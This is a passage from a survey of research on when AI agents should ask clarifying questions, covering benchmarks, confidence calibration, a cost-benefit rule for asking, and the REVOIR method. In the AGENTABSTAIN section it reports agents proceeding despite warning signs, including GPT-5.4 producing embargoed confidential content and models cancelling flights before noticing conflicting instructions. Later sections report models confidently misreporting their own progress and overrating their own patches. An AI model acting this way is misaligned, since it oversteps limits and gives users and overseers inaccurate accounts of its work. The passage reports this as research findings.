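Changing the instructions helped Codex much more than Claude Code. Telling Codex that it must ask, and that it would fail if it didn't, raised its pass rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same instructions raised Claude Code's average by only 0.9 questions, and the best version that Trinh and colleagues found for it raised its pass rate from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to stricter limits on what it was allowed to infer. The original instructions let it skip a question if it could find the answer in the codebase, and it used this permission too freely. It did better when told that even an implied answer in the code was not good enough.

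That rule works on HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure that the code never contains the answer. In a real project the code often does contain it, and an agent following the rule would keep asking people about things it had just read. A developer who borrows these instructions should first count how many questions the agent asks on tasks with no missing information.

### Exploring before the first question

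Exploration can also improve an agent's questions. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. GPT-4o shortened each one, mainly by removing code and error messages. The agents worked from the full version, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full version. When the agents had to question the user, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full version, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54% of its own.

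The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code before asking. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions and Qwen 6.0, but they learned about the same amount. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured this by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task's meaning (0.171 for Claude and 0.179 for Qwen). Claude's questions were also easier for a user to answer, because they were about how the software should behave or how it failed. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

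The simulated user could also tell the agent which files to change. An agent can find this out for itself, and the strongest models gained little from being told. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of tasks when it had asked for the file locations and 61% when it hadn't. Qwen solved 52% when it had asked and 55% when it hadn't, and it often searched for the files even after the user had told it where they were.

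These comparisons involve different models, so exploring may not be the only reason Claude asks better questions. A cleaner test would compare the questions the same model asks before and after exploring. The HiL-Bench ablation comes closer, but it measures how many gaps the agent finds rather than how good its questions are.

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the short or the full report, let them decide whether to ask questions, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking. Each cell shows how often the agent asked about a short report, then how often it asked about a full one.

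| Model | Neutral instructions | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

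Strong encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 tell the two kinds of report apart. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek about almost nothing, and Qwen never asked. As with Codex and Claude Code, instructions that work for one agent can fail with another.

The test counts only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code for five turns and then asks an excellent question is scored as if it never asked. The figures therefore reflect how agents respond to the report itself, and they may underrate agents that explore first.

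### A second agent that watches for gaps

An agent that is editing code may not check whether it is missing information. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) assigned that check to a second agent. The first agent explores the codebase and writes the changes, while the second follows its progress and looks for missing information. Edwards and Schuster tested this design on an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified.

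With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks and a single agent that could ask solved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the paper's June revision, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8% and one with the complete descriptions solved 70.4%. The pair therefore closed almost all of the gap between those last two results, and the single agent that could ask closed about two-fifths of it.

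The pair was also fairly good at judging when not to ask. It asked nothing on 31% of the tasks and solved 77% of those, about the same share as the agent that couldn't ask. The missing details in these tasks apparently didn't matter much or could be found in the code. Dividing the work between two agents helped both models solve more tasks, and Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall success rate as Claude. But Kimi asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude, so it demanded more of the user.

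The watching agent still relies on its own judgement of what is missing. In the ClarifyCodeBench tests reported in *CONTRA*, Edwards and Schuster's method often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's method, which tests whether different answers to a question would change the program, had a higher F1 score with all four models. The two approaches might work well together, with one agent proposing questions during the work and a test discarding those whose answers would not change the program. Neither experiment tested this combination.

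### Tasks on which the agent should act

An agent that always suspects a gap will always be right on HiL-Bench. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one detail, but the agent should do the work in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

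One task is to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, after checking the file against a registry of reports. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is labelled 2024 and the registry lists 2025. The conflict isn't apparent from the request, so the agent has to compare the file with the registry to find it.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all older than the current leaders on HiL-Bench. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. Being good at the work didn't make a model better at recognising when to stop. Within a model, success on one version of a task was almost unrelated to success on the other.

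The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Problems that appeared only during the work were not consistently harder than those visible at the start. The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, averaging 67%, and worst when two sources conflicted, averaging 28%. An agent can hardly overlook a missing tool, because the task is impossible without it, but when sources conflict it can believe one and carry on.

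Access to the evidence isn't enough. In 74% of the failures on problems that appeared during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool result and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, mentioned that a document was marked confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Other agents looked too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were also about as likely to go ahead wrongly on tasks that would change something as on tasks that only called for a report.

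Exploring gives an agent the facts it needs to ask a precise question, and saves the user from questions that the files can answer. But the agent won't necessarily compare those facts with the request. A developer can make the comparison a separate step by having the agent list every gap before it asks anything, which worked well for Li, Gong and colleagues' agent. For actions that are hard to undo, the developer can withhold permission to change anything until the agent has finished reading and made its list.

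## Why reviewing its own work can make a model too confident

On short questions, a model usually estimates its chance of success slightly better after finishing the task than before starting. On long coding tasks, models that read the finished code have judged their chances no better than models that saw only the request, and possibly worse, even though they had more evidence. Much seems to depend on whether the model can observe what its work does or can only read it.

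### Judging a question and judging an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) names two estimates. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, judged from the question alone. P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct.

To get P(IK), the researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the target for that question was 20/30, or about 0.67. P(True) needed no such training. They showed the model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true".

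Both estimates were informative. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. But the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made the wrong ones harder to identify. Showing a model five of its answers to the same question before asking whether one of them was right improved its judgement, especially when the answers were short.

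*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared seven newer models' confidence before and after answering questions on facts, logic and mathematics. AUROC was higher after answering in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, mostly by less than 0.1. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 0.72 to 0.75 in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.50 to 0.79 in mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 in logic, the only combination that didn't improve.

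Kale suggests that working through a long problem gives the model information it can't get from the question. That makes sense for a mathematics problem, which usually states everything needed to solve it. But a coding task may depend on a requirement that the request doesn't mention, and writing the program doesn't reveal it.

### Estimates before and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended P(IK) from questions to whole tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

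Before the work began, this reviewer had the task description and the codebase. Afterward, it also had the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). Both times, it could search and read files but couldn't run anything.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
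| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 0.3. A system that asks for help only when confidence is low would therefore miss most of the failures.

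After reading the patch, GPT's average confidence estimate rose by three points, Claude's fell by three, and Gemini's fell by 22 from almost 100%. AUROC declined for all three models, meaning their estimates became slightly worse at separating solved tasks from failed ones.

That decline may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. None of the differences is statistically significant. All three point the same way, but three independent differences would do so by chance one time in four, and these aren't fully independent because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch brought no measurable benefit, even though it gave the reviewer strictly more information.

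Asking a model before it starts work doesn't eliminate overconfidence either. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the models' predictions fell, but less than their success rates did.

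### How a plausible patch reassures

One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the GPT reviewer put the chance of success at 45%. It said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without an outside reference. After reading the patch, the reviewer listed what the new code did, called the logic sound, and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

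Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch shifts the reviewer's attention from how difficult the task is to how reasonable the code looks. In its early estimate, the model named a fact that someone could look up or ask about, which made the estimate useful beyond its number. The model no longer mentioned that fact in its later review. This single case was chosen to illustrate the explanation, so it doesn't show how often a patch has this effect.

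Another possible reason is that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, the models chose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Kumaran tested questions rather than patches, but if the result carries over, a confident review mainly shows that the model is ready to submit its work.

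Where the work appears in the conversation also affects the model's confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models identical answers, placed either in the model's own message or in the user's. Average confidence was 16–27 points higher when the answer was in the model's own message, depending on the measurement method.

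In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when models rated patches they had written. When the model rated a patch in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same message. For GPT-5, which they examined more closely, the ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference.

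Starting a new conversation for the review is therefore an easy improvement, but it isn't enough. Kaddour and colleagues already used a separate reviewer, and it was still far too confident. In a smaller comparison of 25 cases, they also had models review each other's patches. GPT and Gemini both gave higher estimates for GPT's patches than for Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. A model's preference for its own work can't explain why it also overrates another model's work.

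### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had the reviewer estimate the chance of success when the coding agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |

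Confidence fell as the work went on, then rose again once the patch was complete. The fall was a poor warning of failure because it happened on solved and failed tasks alike, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checks.

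One possible explanation is that a patch may still lack an important piece three-quarters of the way through, so it looks unfinished whether or not the agent is about to add that piece. An agent that asks for help whenever confidence drops below 50% would interrupt the user on many tasks that were going well.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, questioned the agent doing the work and found a different pattern. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

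The Sonnet models' estimates first became better at separating success from failure, then became worse than at the start. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the models would solve, which widened the gap between these and the tasks they would fail. Confidence on the failed tasks rose more slowly, which then narrowed the gap. Estimates made early in the work were therefore more informative than those made near the end. Several of these models' estimates improved again when the models were asked to reflect on their answers after submitting.

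Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. The models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

It's unclear why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the judgment. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent in the middle of its own work, so the bias that Khullar and colleagues found could have affected its answers, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used another agent that was observing.

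Overconfidence affects decisions even when a model weighs its options sensibly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine short coding jobs in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so a job was worth taking if the chance of success was above 50%. The models could solve only half of the jobs. They mostly chose in line with their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs.

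Learning the results of earlier jobs helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back until it accepted about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, despite repeated failures. If a model that can ask for help overestimated its chances, it would make the same kind of mistake by asking too rarely.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

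To reduce overconfidence, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to search for bugs, unusual inputs and gaps before giving an estimate, rather than asking it whether the patch was correct. All three models became less confident, but the change helped some more than others.

| Model | Fall in confidence, solved tasks | Fall in confidence, failed tasks | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug search |
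|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For GPT, the bug search lowered every estimate by about the same amount. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the estimates had been too high. Rescaling the standard estimates with a formula, without a second review, reduced the error to 0.01. Neither method made the estimates better at showing which patches to check.

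Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, so the bug search seems to have found real problems. But these improvements are small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 100 tasks, and the average estimates remained far too high, at 61% for GPT, 47% for Claude and 62% for Gemini. The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the standard review, but it is still cheap if it saves a developer from merging a faulty patch.

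A task from the OpenLibrary project shows how searching for bugs can improve a review. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields to fetch from the search index. The standard reviewer gave this one-line change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the identifier further and found that the function that builds the response would leave it out. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

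Agreement between models can't replace this kind of search. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### Reading the work and seeing what it does

The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment read the finished patches but couldn't run them, so the before-and-after comparison measures only the value of a draft. That makes it closer to Wu and colleagues' Write then Ask, which helped some models and hurt others, than to Execute then Ask, with which all their models decided best when to ask. The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. Together, they suggest that a draft alone is an unreliable basis for judging success, and that running it gives the model information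 it can't get by rereading.

However, being able to run code doesn't guarantee a useful result. The agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment could run any code they chose, but most still didn't judge their success significantly better at the end. They had to decide what to test, and an agent that misunderstands a request can write a test with the same misunderstanding, which its code will then pass.

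*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such tests. A good set of tests has to reproduce the original problem, accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. The best system wrote tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution in 59% of 619 tasks. Its tests met all three requirements in only 9% of tasks.

More checking of the same kind may not help much. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tracked what Qwen3.6-27B did after its own tests first passed. In one harness, it ran about 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it then submitted the patch it already had.

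Evidence from outside the agent's own tests is a better check. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EmbodiedMonitor* with eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated person in a home or office and attempted 100 tasks, such as finding and eating a piece of bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, for example by making the person drop the bread. In most cases the next image and the accompanying text showed what had happened.

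Before each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet. Afterwards, it judged which ones it had met, using the final view and a record of its actions. The later judgements were more accurate than the predictions for all eight models. Some improvement was inevitable, because by the end the models could see random failures that they could not have predicted.

Calibration also improved for all eight models. Expected calibration error fell from 14–55% for the forecasts to 9–35% for the later judgements, but the models remained overconfident. AUROC rose for five models and fell for three. It has a slightly different meaning here because it measures whether confidence separates correct reports about the requirements from incorrect ones, so a model can be justifiably confident when it correctly reports that it failed.

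Seeing the outcome didn't prevent every mistake. In one run, the person dropped the bread before eating it. The model saw the empty hand and concluded that the person had eaten the bread, although it was visible on the floor and the hunger level hadn't changed. In another, the person dropped a mop needed for the task, and a model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

Mistakes like these also distorted the models' forecasts during the task. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its estimate of how much it would complete rose by about 31 points on average, while the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27. But explicit error messages lowered confidence in all eight models. Models can therefore act more easily on a failure that produces an error message than on one they have to notice themselves, and the same is true of faulty database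 queries.

Developers can correct some of the overconfidence afterwards. Yang and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence using its results on other tasks, which reduced the calibration error of the later judgements to 9–14%. But rescaling can't teach a model to notice things it missed, such as the bread on the floor. Training may do more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to state their confidence at each step and scored it against the final outcome of the task. After this training, a weak agent's confidence early in a task reliably predicted whether it would succeed.

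### Predicting failure and predicting that help will work

Even a perfect prediction of failure doesn't show that asking the user would prevent it. None of the agents in the experiments by Kaddour, Barkan or Yang and their colleagues could ask a person for missing information, so the results don't show how many failures an answer would have prevented.

A low confidence score would look the same in both coding examples, but only one of them might require the user's help. The OpenLibrary patch failed because the agent overlooked part of the code. It could fix that mistake itself, and the user has nothing to add. In the qutebrowser task, the early estimate identified a missing name. If the agent can't find it in the documentation, a developer who knows it could supply it in one line.

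What matters for asking is the difference between two estimates:

expected gain from help = P(success with the help) − P(success without it).

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each of two tasks, and an answer from the user would raise that chance to 90% on the first task but only to 35% on the second. Ranking the tasks by their risk of failure treats them as equal, although asking the user is probably worthwhile only on the first.

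Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that a model's estimates can reflect such a difference. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Putting an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. On mathematics problems, P(IK) rose as they revealed more of a worked solution and fell when they supplied a solution to a different problem. Flawed solutions also raised it somewhat, so the estimate doesn't fully reflect whether the help is correct.

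In these tests, the model already had the help. An agent deciding whether to ask has a harder task, because it must estimate the gain before it sees the answer. It can test whether a few plausible answers would change its work, as CONTRA does with programs. It can also list what it doesn't know before it starts, as the qutebrowser reviewer did, and check the list after finishing the patch. If the code looks convincing but the agent still can't trace the name of the Chromium setting to a source, it has a specific question to ask.

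## Turning uncertainty into a decision to ask

A model may have a 40% chance of success because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and asking the user is usually worthwhile only when the request is unclear. A system that asks whenever confidence falls below 50% would interrupt the user in both cases.

### Separate scores for the action and the request

Matsnev has the agent report two scores instead of one. *Action confidence* is its estimate that the next action will move the task forward, given its current understanding of the goal. *Request uncertainty* is its estimate of how much the goal leaves open. At every step, the agent does the following:

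1. It reasons about the situation.
2. It rates request uncertainty and explains the rating. A rating of 0 means that only one interpretation is correct, 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means that critical details are missing.
3. It chooses an action. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the action must be a request for clarification.
4. It rates its action confidence and explains that rating too.

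The method needs only a prompt, so it works with models whose token probabilities are hidden. Matsnev compared it with two methods that use a single confidence score, one of which also keeps earlier scores in the agent's history. All three prompts told the agent to ask when the goal was unclear. Incomplete requests in the online shop left out details such as color, and those in the household gave only goals such as "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full version. The table shows F1 for deciding which tasks to ask about.

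| Model | Shop: one score | Shop: one score, remembered | Shop: two scores | Household: one score | Household: one score, remembered | Household: two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
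| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

Two scores gave the best F1 in nine of the ten comparisons. But half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have had an F1 of 0.67. Only GLM beat that in the shop, and only DeepSeek and GPT-OSS clearly beat it in the household. However, F1 somewhat undervalues agents that are cautious about asking. GPT-5.1 asked about fewer than half of the incomplete household tasks, but 94% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete. It made the right decision on 76% of all household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking.

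In the shop, two models tended to ask about the wrong tasks, those where the request was already complete. The published rates imply that GPT-OSS asked about a quarter of the incomplete requests and more than four-fifths of the complete ones. GPT-5.1 showed the same tendency, though it rarely asked about either kind. Matsnev doesn't explain this. Perhaps any shirt satisfies a bare request for a shirt, while a long list of requirements gives the agent more to be unsure about.

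Raising the threshold can also help one model and hurt another. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, DeepSeek's F1 in the household setting rose from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model, using tasks that resemble the real ones.

Asking for more scores may make the agent worse at its task. On REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-5.1 succeeded 32% of the time when asked for one score and 19% when asked for two. In runs where only the two-score agent failed, it often spent much of its reasoning debating whether the goal was complete. Across all models and tasks, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance.

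Combining action confidence scores over many steps can be misleading. One method takes their geometric mean, so that a single doubtful step lowers the result. For GPT-5.1 on the ordinary household tasks, this separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.90–0.96, but random numbers in place of the scores did about as well (0.92–0.94). The geometric mean of random numbers tends to fall as a run gets longer, and the failed runs were longer, so the combined score mostly measured the length of the run.

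### The rule for asking

Whether a question is worth the user's time depends on how uncertain the model is about the request, how much the answer would help, what is at stake and how much the question would burden the user. Even a good request-uncertainty score measures only the first of these.

Let *p*₀ be the chance of success without an answer and *p*₁ the chance with one. Let *S* be the stakes, meaning how much more a right result is worth than a wrong one, and *C* the cost of asking, in the same units. Acting now is worth *p*₀*S* on average, and asking first is worth *p*₁*S* − *C*. Asking is better when *p*₁*S* − *C* > *p*₀*S*, or

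(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S* > *C*.

The manager's question about active customers can serve as an example, with invented values. A right list is worth 10 minutes more than a wrong one, and answering a clarifying question takes the manager 3 minutes. If the manager answers, the model has a 0.8 chance of producing the right list, since it could still make a mistake in the query.

| Situation | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Stakes | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
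|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before running the draft | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Act |
| After an empty result | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Ask |
| After an empty result, with signs of a wrong date format | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Check the dates |
| Before running the draft, for a report to investors | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 3 | Ask |

Before running the draft query, the model expects to gain only 2 minutes from a question that takes 3, so it runs the query without asking. The empty result lowers *p*₀, its chance of success without an answer, to 0.2. The expected gain from asking rises to 6 minutes, so the question becomes worthwhile. With the same stakes, a question that takes 3 minutes, and *p*₁ at 0.8, the model should ask whenever *p*₀ is below 0.5.

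The third case has the same low chance of success as the second, but the manager's definition of "active" wouldn't fix the dates, so a bad result has to change both estimates. In the last case, the model knows no more than in the first, but the higher stakes justify asking.

The rule also gives a way to judge a policy afterwards. The flip rate that Wu and colleagues measure is the average of *p*₁ − *p*₀ over the tasks on which a model asked. With stakes of 10 and a penalty of 3 per question, asking is worthwhile overall if the flip rate is above 0.3.

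Overconfidence can distort the rule when a model overestimates mainly *p*₀, for example because a finished draft looks convincing. If *p*₀ is really 0.35 and the model estimates it at 0.7, the expected gain in the example appears to be 1 minute instead of 4.5, and the model doesn't ask. If the model overestimates both chances by the same amount, the difference between them stays correct and the rule isn't distorted.

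### Simulating what an answer would change

To use the rule, a model has to estimate *p*₁ before it has the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, REVOIR, that does this by simulation. REVOIR keeps several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It writes a few possible questions, and a language model answers them as the user would if one of the guesses were true. After each simulated answer, REVOIR updates the weights and estimates how good its next action would then be. The average of these estimates, minus a penalty for the effort of reading and answering the question, is the value of asking. REVOIR asks only if this exceeds the value of acting now.

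In the manager's case, REVOIR might give "logged in" a weight of 0.6 and "placed an order" 0.4. It would simulate the manager's answer under each meaning and find that the second answer leads to a different query. If the two queries seemed likely to satisfy the manager equally well, the question would have little value despite the uncertainty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

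| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | One-eleventh as many as always asking |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% | One-fifth as many as the fine-tuned policy |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44% | Not restricted by a cost |

Without examples, REVOIR's meals scored about the same as those of an agent that always asked, and it asked far fewer questions. With examples, it scored about six points higher than that agent, but better timing doesn't explain the whole gain, because examples of what other users like also improve its guesses. The version without examples is therefore the fairer comparison. The penalty for asking a question was almost zero in these tests, so REVOIR mostly stopped asking because it estimated that the answers would change very little.

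Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a version that chooses questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. Information gain can be high even when the user's answer wouldn't change the model's response. If "active" has four equally likely meanings, a question that identifies the right one removes two bits of uncertainty, but it has no value if all four meanings produce the same list of customers. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but requested 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications.

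More reasoning by the model didn't have the same effect as REVOIR's simulations. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked for very few clarifications at any reasoning effort above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra reasoning to try to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

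The choice also depends on whether the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose the manager notices a wrong list and explains the mistake in 3 minutes, after which the model has a 0.8 chance of success. Even after the empty result, showing the list is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 10 − 3) = 6 on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, because the manager always has to spend the 3 minutes. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, when users could correct wrong answers.

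This calculation assumes that the manager notices the mistake before it does harm and that the correction contains the missing fact. In Tang and colleagues' study, the people playing the operator often left that fact out, while REVOIR's tests used simulated users who replied more reliably. The system also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a follow-up. It makes several model calls for every decision, which may be too slow or expensive for a small request.

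### Policies that learn when to ask

Training can replace some of those calls. Earlier experiments trained a model on HiL-Bench by rewarding questions that found known gaps. Three other methods from 2026 differ in how they derive rewards or training examples and in what information the model has when it decides whether to ask.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the clarifier, to monitor a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier receives the conversation and the result of the latest tool call, such as a failed search for an order. It then either asks the user a question or lets the agent continue.

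The reward for a question depends on how much the answer helps the model predict the user's true goal, *G*. If *x* is everything the clarifier has seen, *q* the question, *a* the answer and *L* the length of the goal in tokens, the reward is

(1/*L*) log P(*G* | *x*, *q*, *a*) − (1/*L*) log P(*G* | *x*).

A reward of 0.15 means that the tokens of the goal became about 16% more likely on average. The reward for not asking is zero, and the reward for a distracting exchange can be negative. The simulated user revealed information only in response to specific questions, because otherwise even a vague question would have earned a high reward.

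Deng and colleagues tested the clarifier with five agents on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps in total. A larger untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, but there were only 50 of them, so each one noticeably affects the result.

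The clarifier's benefit depended on the reward used to train it, and rewarding questions that seemed sensible did not always help. In an experiment with one of the agents, Deng and colleagues trained another clarifier to write questions that a language model judged to be good. It did as well as the information-gain clarifier on retail tasks, but on airline tasks the agent's success rate was 8%, compared with 17% with the information-gain clarifier and 14% with no clarifier.

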